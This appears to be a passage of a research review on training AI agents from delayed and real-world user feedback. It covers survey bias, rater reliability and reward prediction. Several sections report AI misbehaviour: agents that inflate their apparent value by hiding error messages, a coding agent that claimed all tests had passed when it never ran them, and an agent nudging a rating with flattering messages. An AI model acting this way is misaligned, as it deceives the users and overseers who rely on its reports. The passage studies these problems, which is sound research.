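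BITE's consent design suits delayed questions because users know which decision their records concern when they choose whether to share them. The extension records the sites visited, the times and the page titles on the user's own computer. At the second rating, it shows the period in question and asks to share only the relevant records from that period, rather than asking for general access at the start. The user can refuse each time. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as choosing individual pages. In June, the household app could similarly ask to see the airline's messages about one flight rather than the whole mailbox.

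Over two weeks, BITE captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart. The table shows how their ratings changed.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | .083 |

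In every row, ratings moved mostly towards a worse opinion of the response, which for harmfulness means a higher rating. Only the change in trust had a p-value below the usual threshold of .05, and this result is fragile. If there were no real changes, five independent tests would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one result below .05. A common correction for five tests lowers the threshold to .01, and the p-value for trust is not below that.

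The 71 pairs also came from only eight people, about nine pairs each, so one or two disillusioned users could account for much of the pattern. For clarity, if 29 independent ratings had all fallen, the p-value would have been far below .001. The usual approximation for this test gives the reported value of .068 when there are only four data points and all of them fall. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do not say what they counted as one data point, but their tests probably used one average per person. That would be the right choice, but the clarity finding would then rest on about four people.

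All eight participants were under 35, and most were students. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations and travel for 5.8%, or about 11. A student can often tell within two days whether homework help was any good, but the family has to wait until June. The study also had no comparison group that gave second ratings without a related email, so some of the decline may come from asking twice. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of the chatbot's tendency to flatter.

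The interviews help explain the changes. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings after reading several papers on the topic of a school project. Both had learned something new rather than simply feeling differently after time had passed, and a developer would want to know what they had learned before changing a model.

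### Good advice and bad luck

New information can also mislead people. They tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when nobody could have predicted the result. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Suppose the agent had booked a connection that 95% of travellers make, and fog then closed the airport. The parent might rate this sensible booking two out of five.

The harm depends on what the developer does with the rating. If 950 of 1,000 families on similar trips make their connection and give a five, and the other 50 miss it and give a two, the average is 4.85, so bad luck barely affects it. But if the agent stores one family's two as an instruction to avoid connections, that family will pay for direct flights for years because fog made them miss a connection once.

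Luck can also hide bad advice. Suppose the agent always skips travel insurance to save money, and one trip in 100 ends in a large bill that insurance would have covered. If 20 families each take one trip, there is an 82% chance that none of them gets such a bill. All 20 would be pleased with the saving, and their delayed ratings would make skipping insurance look safe. For rare and serious losses, a developer needs many more reports or a separate estimate of the risk.

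The RLHS experiments hardly test this objection. In them, the outcome depended on features the chatbot could already see, so a disappointing purchase usually meant bad advice. The proof that longer hindsight helps also assumes that people make only random errors in judging what they have seen. Outcome bias is a systematic error, and waiting longer does not remove it.

The app could ask the parent how the trip went and, separately, whether the booking was reasonable given what the agent knew in February. It should show the February record alongside the second question. Even so, people who know how something ended often think it was predictable all along, an error called *hindsight bias*. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't tell whether their participants' revisions reflect better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias.

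People may also feel better or worse for reasons unrelated to the advice, and a comparison group helps with this problem. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advice group said they had followed the advice. On a five-point scale, those who said they had followed it rated its effect on how they felt as about one point higher than those who had not.

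People who followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same one-point benefit, and the advice group's wellbeing was no better than the control group's. Without a control group, the reported benefit would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked. The household app's developer could likewise compare flights the agent booked with similar flights that families booked themselves. If both get lower ratings in June, the agent may not be the cause.

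### Fading memory and missing answers

By June, the parent may remember the missed connection but not what the agent said about it. BITE deals with this by showing participants the original exchange, and they said their browsing records also helped them remember how they reached a decision.

A lower rating later can still mean either that people have learned something or that their enthusiasm has faded. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people were initially more willing to recommend a goal-setting chatbot than people in the control group were to recommend what they had used, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the gap was 0.32. It may have shrunk because people had a more considered view of the chatbot or because they remembered a pleasant session less clearly.

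Delay doesn't always lower people's opinions much. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of people who used a chatbot reported a sudden insight during the session. A week later, 55.7% of those who responded did, still more than twice the rate in the control group. The developer has to estimate the effect of delay from data on the kind of task in question, rather than subtract a fixed amount from all immediate ratings.

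Many people never answer a second time. BITE obtained a second answer for 39% of conversations. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 439 of 1,182 chatbot users (37%) completed a second survey about a year after the first, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, but only over two to three weeks.

Missing answers leave a lot of room for error. If 40% of families rate their trip afterwards and 20% of those report a bad booking, at least 8% of all the families had one. If every family that didn't answer also had a bad booking, the figure would be 68%. The developer can narrow this range by checking records that don't depend on a reply, such as missed flights and refund claims.

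### The cost of waiting

Delay also slows correction. If a February update makes the agent choose tight connections too often, and 1,000 households each book one trip a month, the agent will make about 4,000 bookings before the first June reports arrive. The developer may have replaced the model by then, in which case the reports will describe a model no longer in use.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as RLHS, studies agents that store each user's preferences in a written memory and update it after a correction. It proves that when preferences change and the agent never receives feedback after acting, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If the user corrects the first mistake after each change, and the agent has no other uncertainty about what the user wants, the agent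 makes at most about one mistake per change.

The proof assumes that the correction arrives before the next task. If the family switches to oat milk and its correction arrives ten orders late, the agent can buy the wrong milk 11 times. Immediate reports are better for mistakes that people can see at once, like the wrong milk, and delayed reports are better for mistakes that take time to appear. A developer who replaced immediate reports with delayed ones would fix the immediately visible mistakes more slowly for no benefit.

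Simulating outcomes avoids the wait, but a simulator can only produce consequences that its model can predict. The parent's June report is valuable because it can include consequences the model can't predict. If summer queues at the connecting airport have doubled since the simulator's training data ended, real families will experience the longer queues before the simulator's predictions include them.

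Waiting for a real outcome gives the agent time to influence the rating. In RLHS, the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the conversation, but a deployed agent keeps talking to the family between February and June. It could blame the airline in a sympathetic message just before the app asks for the second rating. *Position* (2026), a paper on training AI towards people's aspirations, argues that flattery can't change an outcome, so measuring outcomes leaves less room for gaming than asking for approval. A delayed rating is based on a real outcome, but it is still a form of approval. Pairing it with a plain fact, such as whether the family caught the flight, makes the signal harder to influence.

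### Training on later feedback in 2026

Several 2026 papers train agents on information that arrives after an action, but its delay and source vary widely. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference datasets that cover longer periods.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's reactions, but waits only until the user's next message to collect them. The method runs the model again with that message added and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. Training then makes the model less likely to use the words whose probability fell. In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint added, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them.

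After training on about 14,000 conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0. This test measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. In principle, a developer could use the parent's June comment in place of the next message, but the experiments do not show whether this would work when the comment arrives four months later and is mostly about an airport.

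Other work uses longer delays but no human ratings. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through weeks of replayed events. One of its methods leaves the model's weights unchanged and ends each simulated day by giving the agent a note that lists its past commitments and how they turned out.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) do change their agents' weights. The agents buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If an agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. The score is profit, so the agent can't improve it by pleasing anyone.

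The nine leading models that Bansal and colleagues studied closely often failed to act on what they had written down. In 69 of the 323 runs where customers reacted to short deliveries, the models wrote down the connection between the shortages and the falling orders. In only 12 of those did they also protect all their customers from further shortages within the next three days.

Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, starting from situations recorded in earlier runs. On a business it had not seen, the model withdrew protection from customers about once per run, down from 5.8 times, and the share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true effect could be zero. The trained agent kept its promises to customers more reliably, but it still bought too little stock early and had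 to pay for emergency supplies. An AI travel agent trained on June reports could similarly learn to avoid tight connections but then book long ones that leave a family in an airport overnight.

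## How far the reports can be trusted

An honest rating can still mislead a developer. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, respondents get bored or forget, and nobody who delegates a task sees everything the agent did. Collecting more reports averages out random mistakes, but not errors that push most answers in the same direction.

### Who chooses to answer

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who do not. Suppose an app asks for a thumbs up or down after each of 1,000 sessions, of which 800 satisfied the user and 200 did not. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users answer, the developer receives 16 positive answers and 20 negative ones. Only 44% of the answers are positive, although 80% of the sessions satisfied the user, and the figure would still be 44% with a million sessions.

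A developer who knows the two response rates can correct this by dividing each answer by the probability of receiving it. Each positive answer then stands for 1/0.02 = 50 sessions, and each negative one for 1/0.10 = 10:

(16 × 50) / (16 × 50 + 20 × 10) = 800 / 1,000 = 80%

Developers rarely know these rates, because they would first need to know how satisfied the silent users were. The 36 answers are compatible with any number of satisfied users from 16 to 980. The estimate depends entirely on how much more often the developer thinks dissatisfied users answer:

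| Assumed response rate of dissatisfied users, relative to satisfied users | Estimated share of satisfied users |
|---|---|
| Half | 29% |
| Equal | 44% |
| Double | 62% |
| Five times | 80% |
| Ten times | 89% |

The direction of the bias also varies. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to predict customers' satisfaction from their transcripts, including customers who never returned a rating. The 537 sessions with a survey response averaged 3.62, and the 8,343 without one averaged 2.91. Satisfied customers responded more often in this case, so the surveyed sessions overstated average satisfaction by about two-thirds of a point. The researchers could check the predictions only where a rating existed, so the lower figure depends on the model being equally accurate for customers who didn't respond.

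*From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) argues that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral users do, and that asking people directly introduces a different bias. If the household app replaces its button with a weekly prompt, the average rating could change even though the agent hasn't.

Frequent users may also be over-represented. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI assistants, 81.4% of the people who finished were daily users, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of the people who stopped had rated it, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

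These biases matter most when few people answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers using a coding assistant gave a thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns, covering 2% of conversations. Researchers often give non-response bias little attention. Of the 421 studies of written student course evaluations covered in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), only 22 discussed or analysed it.

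A common partial remedy is *raking*, which *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) applies to product surveys. Raking gives more weight to under-represented groups until the sample matches the whole user population on known characteristics, such as how often people use the product. This works if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. In the example above, suppose dissatisfied users answer five times as often among both new and long-standing users, and 80% of each group is satisfied. Both groups would then show 44% satisfaction, so reweighting them would not bring the figure closer to 80%.

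*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) shows that such weighting can even add bias when satisfaction affects who answers. It proposes studying when answers arrive. If negative answers come early and positive ones later, for example, users who never answer may be happier than the average respondent. That inference assumes that people who never answer resemble those who answer late, which the developer can't confirm from the answers alone.

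The developer can check more directly by contacting a random sample of the users who did not answer. In the example, 784 of these 964 users were satisfied, so a developer who called 100 of them would find about 81 satisfied users, which would bring the overall estimate close to 80%. This would work only if nearly all of the 100 answered the call.

Random prompting stops parents from choosing which of the agent's actions to report on, but they can still ignore the prompts. The developer can see which questions went unanswered, and may find that parents skip the ones about refunds.

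### Careless answers and fatigue

People who do answer may tap any answer just to dismiss the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), paid participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions taken from their own ChatGPT histories. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Careless answers distort results most when the question is about a rare event. Suppose 2% of the household agent's purchases are unwelcome, and the app asks about random purchases. If 5% of the replies are random taps on "yes" or "no", the developer will see complaints about 4.4% of purchases (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50%), and more than half of those complaints will be mistakes.

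Repeating a question helps to measure this noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. An error rate of one in five would produce about the same overall result, because two independent reports of a fixed preference, each correct 80% of the time, match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). However, some participants may have changed their minds or called the second comparison a tie.

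The household app could ask the parent to rate the same grocery order twice in one week, when the parent has learned nothing new about it. The typical difference between the two ratings would show how much of the flight rating's drop from five to two could be noise. But a parent who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they are. Each repeat also replaces a question about something else.

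Fatigue makes answers shorter and vaguer over time. *Enhancing Response Quality by Children in Voice-based Sleep Diaries* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether live feedback could prevent this. As a child spoke, the diary app counted the distinct details in the answer and judged whether it was relevant and clear. It showed the result live as a score, a smiley or both. An irrelevant or unclear answer scored zero, however long it was.

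In a laboratory study, 36 children aged 7 to 12 tried three versions of a diary. The quality of their answers averaged 3.98 when the diary gave a numerical score as feedback, 3.75 when it showed a smiley and 2.81 when it gave no feedback. Another 24 children then used the diary at home for four days with feedback and four days without, and half of them started with feedback. Average quality was 2.65 or 2.98 with feedback, depending on the order, and 2.00 or 1.66 without it. Quality rose by about 0.21 points a day with feedback and fell by about 0.15 points a day without it.

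This is good evidence that feedback encourages children to give fuller answers for a few days. Chen and colleagues did not check the answers against an independent record of sleep, so the study does not show whether the answers became more accurate. One child who had said "9 PM" without feedback might add, with feedback, that a computer game with a brother came first, but that detail doesn't make the bedtime any more likely to be right. Some children also kept talking after they had finished answering, to earn another smiley.

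Adults, like children, are often unsure what a developer needs to know, so the household app could also show a parent whether a comment names the item and explains what went wrong. But the children were trained by a researcher and received Lego sets, and the study did not test adults in their fifth month of giving feedback. The app should also avoid rewarding length or praise, because a parent could then get a smiley for a long, cheerful comment that doesn't help the developer.

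### Different uses of the scale

One parent gives five out of five unless something goes wrong, while another gives a five only for exceptional results. In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues note that reducing a judgement to a single score can be hard for people and produces subjective, variable results.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured the effect. Paid workers rated 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, with about five workers per conversation. Müller and colleagues modelled each rating as a sum:

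rating = overall average + quality of the conversation + leniency of the rater + noise

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the conversations' quality. For satisfaction, it was 0.30 for a single rating and 0.69 for the average of about five. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters. Under a simpler model that did not separate out leniency, reliability was zero. The workers largely agreed about which conversations were better, but they differed so much in leniency that this agreement did not show in their raw scores.

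A household has one or two raters, so the developer can't average over 21 of them. Comparing each parent's ratings with that parent's own average removes any constant leniency, but it also makes a family that gets terrible service every week look normal. To tell strict parents from badly served ones, the developer could ask every parent to rate the same invented booking.

When several people judge the same thing, a model can also estimate how reliable each person is. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method in 1979 for combining clinicians' judgements. It starts with something like a majority vote, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and recalculates the likely answers with more weight on the reliable raters. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

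Suppose three relatives judge whether a booking was reasonable. From earlier judgements, the model estimates that the grandmother is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. The grandmother says the booking was bad, and the others say it was fine. The probability of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the booking was bad and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it was fine. If both were equally likely beforehand, the model estimates the chance that the booking was bad as 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, despite the majority.

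Pooling ratings from several people helps in practice, though the gain was modest in one recent case. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared an expert's labels for hate speech on TikTok with those of paid annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the expert's agreement was 0.73 with the annotators' majority vote and averaged 0.65 with individual annotators.

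Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each question has a correct answer and that, given that answer, raters make their mistakes independently. If two parents read the same misleading summary from the agent, they will agree with each other and the model will rate both as more reliable. If one parent wants cheap flights and the other wants short ones, neither is wrong. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) makes this point about experts and cites earlier research showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators.

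### Memory, politeness and the effect of being asked

A rating of the past month also depends on which parts of it people remember. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues asked volunteers to hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer, though still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, which involved more total pain but ended less painfully.

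This is an example of the *peak-end rule*, the tendency to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, largely ignoring how long it lasted. In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern among patients recalling colonoscopies.

The family will remember a missed flight because it stands out. Spending five minutes a day correcting the grocery order adds up to about 15 hours over six months, but no single day is memorable, so an overall rating in July may barely reflect it. Asking about particular orders and adding up the answers would give a better estimate of the total burden. The overall rating is still useful because the family's memory of the agent probably influences whether they keep it more than the total burden does.

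People also give more favourable answers when the person asking seems to have a stake in them. In 450 interviews in Bangalore, Dell and colleagues (2012) found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they thought the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. They were about five times as likely to do so when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Computers can produce a similar effect. In a 1999 study by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when the same computer asked the questions than when they answered on another computer or on paper. The household app should therefore ask its questions on a neutral screen, rather than have the agent ask whether it did a good job.

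Asking people for their opinion can change what they do next. Dholakia and Morwitz reported in 2002 that a financial company's customers who took part in a satisfaction survey were more than three times as likely to open new accounts over the following year as customers who weren't surveyed. They were also less than half as likely to leave. Regular questions could have the opposite effect when an agent makes mistakes, since they may teach a family to look for those mistakes.

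A developer can measure part of this effect by not questioning a random group of households and comparing how often each group cancels the service or reverses the agent's purchases. The comparison would not show whether the questions had changed people's opinions, because the households that weren't questioned would not have given theirs.

### What people cannot see

People judging a chatbot's answer can usually read all of it, but when they judge an agent's work they see only a summary, a receipt and perhaps a delivery. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents the first formal theory of what happens when people give feedback on behaviour they only partly observe.

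In the theory, people judge the agent by an average over their beliefs, as with foresight value, but these beliefs are about what has already happened:

apparent value = average of G(s), with s drawn from the person's beliefs given what they saw

Here, s is a possible sequence of events and G(s) is its true value to the person. The *overestimation error* is how far the apparent value is above the true value, and the *underestimation error* is how far it is below.

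Suppose the agent claims a refund for missing milk and the shop refuses. The failure is worth −1 to the family, and an uneventful week is worth 0. If the agent reports the refusal, the apparent value is −1, which is correct. If it says nothing, the parent might think there is a 10% chance of an unreported failure. The apparent value is then −0.1, an overestimate of 0.9. Under the sigmoid formula that reward models use, the parent would prefer the silent week to the one with the report about 71% of the time, although the two were equally bad.

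Standard RLHF assumes that people saw everything, so it learns how good behaviour looks to them. Suppose that training on this apparent value produces behaviour that isn't truly best, and that events fully determine what the person sees. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained agent must then show at least one of two faults, compared with a truly optimal agent that the training would not have chosen. The first is *deceptive inflation*, where the agent looks better by making people overestimate its behaviour more. The second is *overjustification*, where it sacrifices real value to make people underestimate its behaviour less.

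Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. If the person trusts a clean log too much, the agent can redirect error messages to keep them out of it, which is deceptive inflation. If the person is too suspicious of a short log, the agent may learn to print pages of unwanted detail. A grocery agent with the second fault might send a parent 12 messages to prove that it had compared bread prices.

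A developer who knew exactly what people believed could correct for some of this. In four small tests with simulated people whose beliefs were known, training that accounted for those beliefs found the best behaviour in three, while standard training found it in none. Lang and colleagues also prove that if the feedback is otherwise enough to determine the true values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

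Even if we knew exactly what people believed, their ratings would leave some of their preferences unknown. If a successful installation looks the same to a person whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, no number of ratings can show how much the person would mind the suppression. Likewise, if an agent shares a family's address with a marketing company and the family never finds out, the family's ratings can't show how they would feel about it.

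*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a simpler precaution for cases where the only problem is that the person sees less than the agent did. During training, the reward model receives only what the person saw. If it received the full record, it could learn from the parent's happy rating that a log containing a refused refund deserves five out of five. To do this, the household app would have to store each rating with the exact summary shown on the screen.

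Later evidence suggests that people see very little of what agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the agent's closing message made four claims about them. On average, the message referred to only 9.4% of the actions. In one session, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them.

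The low percentage isn't alarming in itself, because a summary has to leave things out. It is more worrying that the omissions barely depended on whether the work was good. Messages from sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than messages from other sessions. A developer who rates a session from its closing message would therefore get little warning of bad work from the message's length or detail.

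### Showing people the record

The obvious remedy is to show people what the agent did before they rate it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one participant had turned off previews of the agent's actions on the webpage and did not notice that the agent had put four croissants in the shopping cart. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user who opened a visual record of a long coding task, found three errors marked in red, and worked out that the agent had been unable to save its results. This is one of three examples, so it shows that a record can help but not how often.

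Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested the remedy more carefully in three studies of 12 people each, all with an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants had the agent's full record of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed the child's ticket price, which it did in six attempts. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them found the right answer.

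The second study compared ways of summarising the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary designs, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

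The final study tested an improved interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are imprecise because the study had 12 participants, but they suggest that a rating is not trustworthy just because the person had access to the record.

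For the February booking, a short list of assumptions would probably help more than a log of every page the agent visited. The parent could read "Assumed that 50 minutes is enough to change planes" and disagree. The app could ask for one rating before showing the list and another afterwards. If the second rating is often lower, the agent's ordinary summaries are leaving out things that matter to people. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design with simulated users, who rate an agent when it delivers its work and again after checking the changes it made to a website.

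### Users compared with paid annotators

Paid annotators avoid some of these problems. A developer can give them a random sample of the agent's work, require an answer for every item, and show them the complete log. Annotators also have no reason to exaggerate a complaint in the hope of a refund. But annotators paid per task have a reason to rush, and they lack the incentive users have to describe a problem carefully if that might get it fixed.

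Frik and colleagues describe users' feedback as cheaper, more closely tied to context, and potentially more representative than trained annotators' feedback. Whether it is more representative depends on which users answer.

Annotators often disagree. The table lists the figure for users alongside figures from *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Alpha measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

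| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Users with themselves after three days | 68% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Two annotators comparing user satisfaction in two dialogues | 47% with ties, 65% without |
| *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* | Annotators rating conversational recommenders | Alpha 0.44 |
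| *HumanAgencyBench* | Each worker with the average of the others, on assistants' responses | Alpha 0.32 |
| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* | Crowd workers with human coders, on texts from 14 papers | Alpha 0.20 |

These figures don't show that users are better judges, because the tasks differ and the first row measures whether people are consistent with themselves, while the others measure whether different people agree. In the last two studies, language models agreed with the human reference better than the crowd workers did, with alphas of 0.58 and 0.33, so replacing a single annotator with a model may not lose much.

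Users know more than others do about what they want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model received notes about each user and predicted which of two answers the user had strongly preferred. It was right 59.6% of the time, while a model trained on other users' choices was right 72.8% of the time. The first model also chose personalised answers, which used the notes, much more often than the users did. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%. Paid annotators did not attempt the same predictions, but they would face the same difficulty, because they could know facts about a person without knowing when that person wants them mentioned.

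Expertise can matter more than knowing one's own goals. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined AI responses to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. They looked for places where the response endorsed the writer's view of events or moral judgement of others, which can reinforce a harmful interpretation. Untrained raters, by majority vote, detected only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters both identified.

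The untrained raters also found a "friend" version of the AI about as helpful as a "therapist" version, although the friend endorsed people's views more and challenged them less. These raters were judging responses to strangers' posts. The people who wrote the posts might have noticed even less, because the AI was agreeing with them.

For the household agent, a developer could divide the questions by who can answer them. With the family's permission, a paid reviewer with travel experience could check the full logs of a few randomly chosen bookings. The reviewer could find the later flight that cost twenty euros more, and the parent could say whether the family would have paid for it.

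## Turning reports into changes in the agent

Suppose the parent answers that the family would gladly have paid twenty euros more for the later flight. The agent will keep booking tight connections until the developer uses that answer to change its behaviour. The developer could use the report to help predict how other families would rate their bookings, and reward the agent for high predicted ratings. Other options are to train the agent's model on the parent's words, or to leave the model alone and write a note about this family for the agent to read before its next booking.

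### Predicting the answers people did not give

Recommendation platforms face the same shortage of reports as the household app. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a large commercial platform that asks users to rate recently viewed items from one to five. Users answer only about 2% of these surveys, and there is roughly one rating for every few thousand interactions. Behaviour alone was a poor substitute for ratings, because in more than two million rated interactions, people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

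Their method fills in the missing ratings and trains on them:

1. A neural network takes the user's history, the item, its creator and the time the user spent on it. It learns from the survey answers to predict the probability of a four or a five.
2. The network makes the same prediction for the items that users viewed but didn't rate.
3. The system multiplies the prediction by the platform's usual measure of engagement to get a reward.
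4. The recommender learns to choose items that earn more reward.

How the system combines the two numbers affects which content it favours. Suppose a user spends 20 minutes on a sensational video with a predicted probability of 0.6, and 10 minutes on a documentary with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the numbers gives rewards of 12 and 9, so the recommender still favours the sensational video. Christakopoulou and colleagues got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the probability was below 0.75, which would make the rewards here 0 and 9.

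They tested this version on live traffic for over a month against a recommender trained only on engagement. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures rely on a separate model's predictions of satisfaction, so users' own responses are more convincing evidence. One- and two-star survey answers fell by 1.89%, and users dismissed 3.03% fewer items, even though the predictor was not trained on dismissals. The effects are small, but the new reward changed only one of several components that propose items.

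A predictor can also spread non-response bias. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people tend to answer surveys about items they loved. They gave low ratings extra weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the mix of answers they had received. That adjustment can't recover the answers of dissatisfied people who ignored the survey, and the network then carries the resulting upward bias into its predictions for thousands of unrated interactions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) adds that most existing methods have trouble keeping a few ratings in line with a much larger volume of behavioural data, especially when the system keeps learning.

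The same behaviour can also mean different things in different products. In ordinary web search, a long visit to a page suggests the search went well. If an AI-written summary appears above the results, a long visit may mean the summary left the question unanswered or made the user curious to read more. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected 6,589 searches in which users rated such a summary from one to five. Their method, STaRS, gives a language model the query, the summary and a description of what the user did. The model first classifies each action as suggesting satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then predicts the rating.

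On 1,318 searches kept out of training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings, compared with 0.37 for the best method that used only the query and the summary and 0.41 for the best older method that used behaviour. The average error was still 1.08 points on a five-point scale. The predictions account for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, which may be enough to compare two versions of a product over thousands of searches but is a weak basis for judging any one user's rating. Wang and colleagues trained only the predictor, so their results don't show what would happen to the summaries if a developer used its predictions as a reward.

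The household app's developer would face the same ambiguity. A parent who opens the airline's website just after the agent books a flight could be choosing seats or looking for a way to cancel.

### Training on what people write

A complaint typed into a chat is an unsolicited self-report. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% contained praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

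*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns such messages into training data automatically. It finds replies that contain feedback and uses them to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers for fine-tuning. The resulting dataset has about 20,000 conversations, roughly 3% of WildChat at the time. An early version of the method ends with an evaluation guided by what users asked for. Shi and colleagues report that models trained on the dataset matched user preferences significantly better, both on standard tests and on their own checklists. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues) uses feedback without building pairs. It extracts 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and trains a reward model to predict the level of satisfaction each one expresses.

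Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). Its two versions both start with a *persona* for each user, a short description of the user's preferences drawn from their past conversations.

In the version with *user-guided rewrites*, the model reads a complaint and rewrites the answer that caused it. For instance, if a user asked for statistics, the rewrite includes some. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, with the original as the rejected one. Any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original is discarded.

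The version with *user-based rewards* also works for requests that nobody commented on. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair. A user's old complaints about missing statistics can therefore affect training on these requests too.

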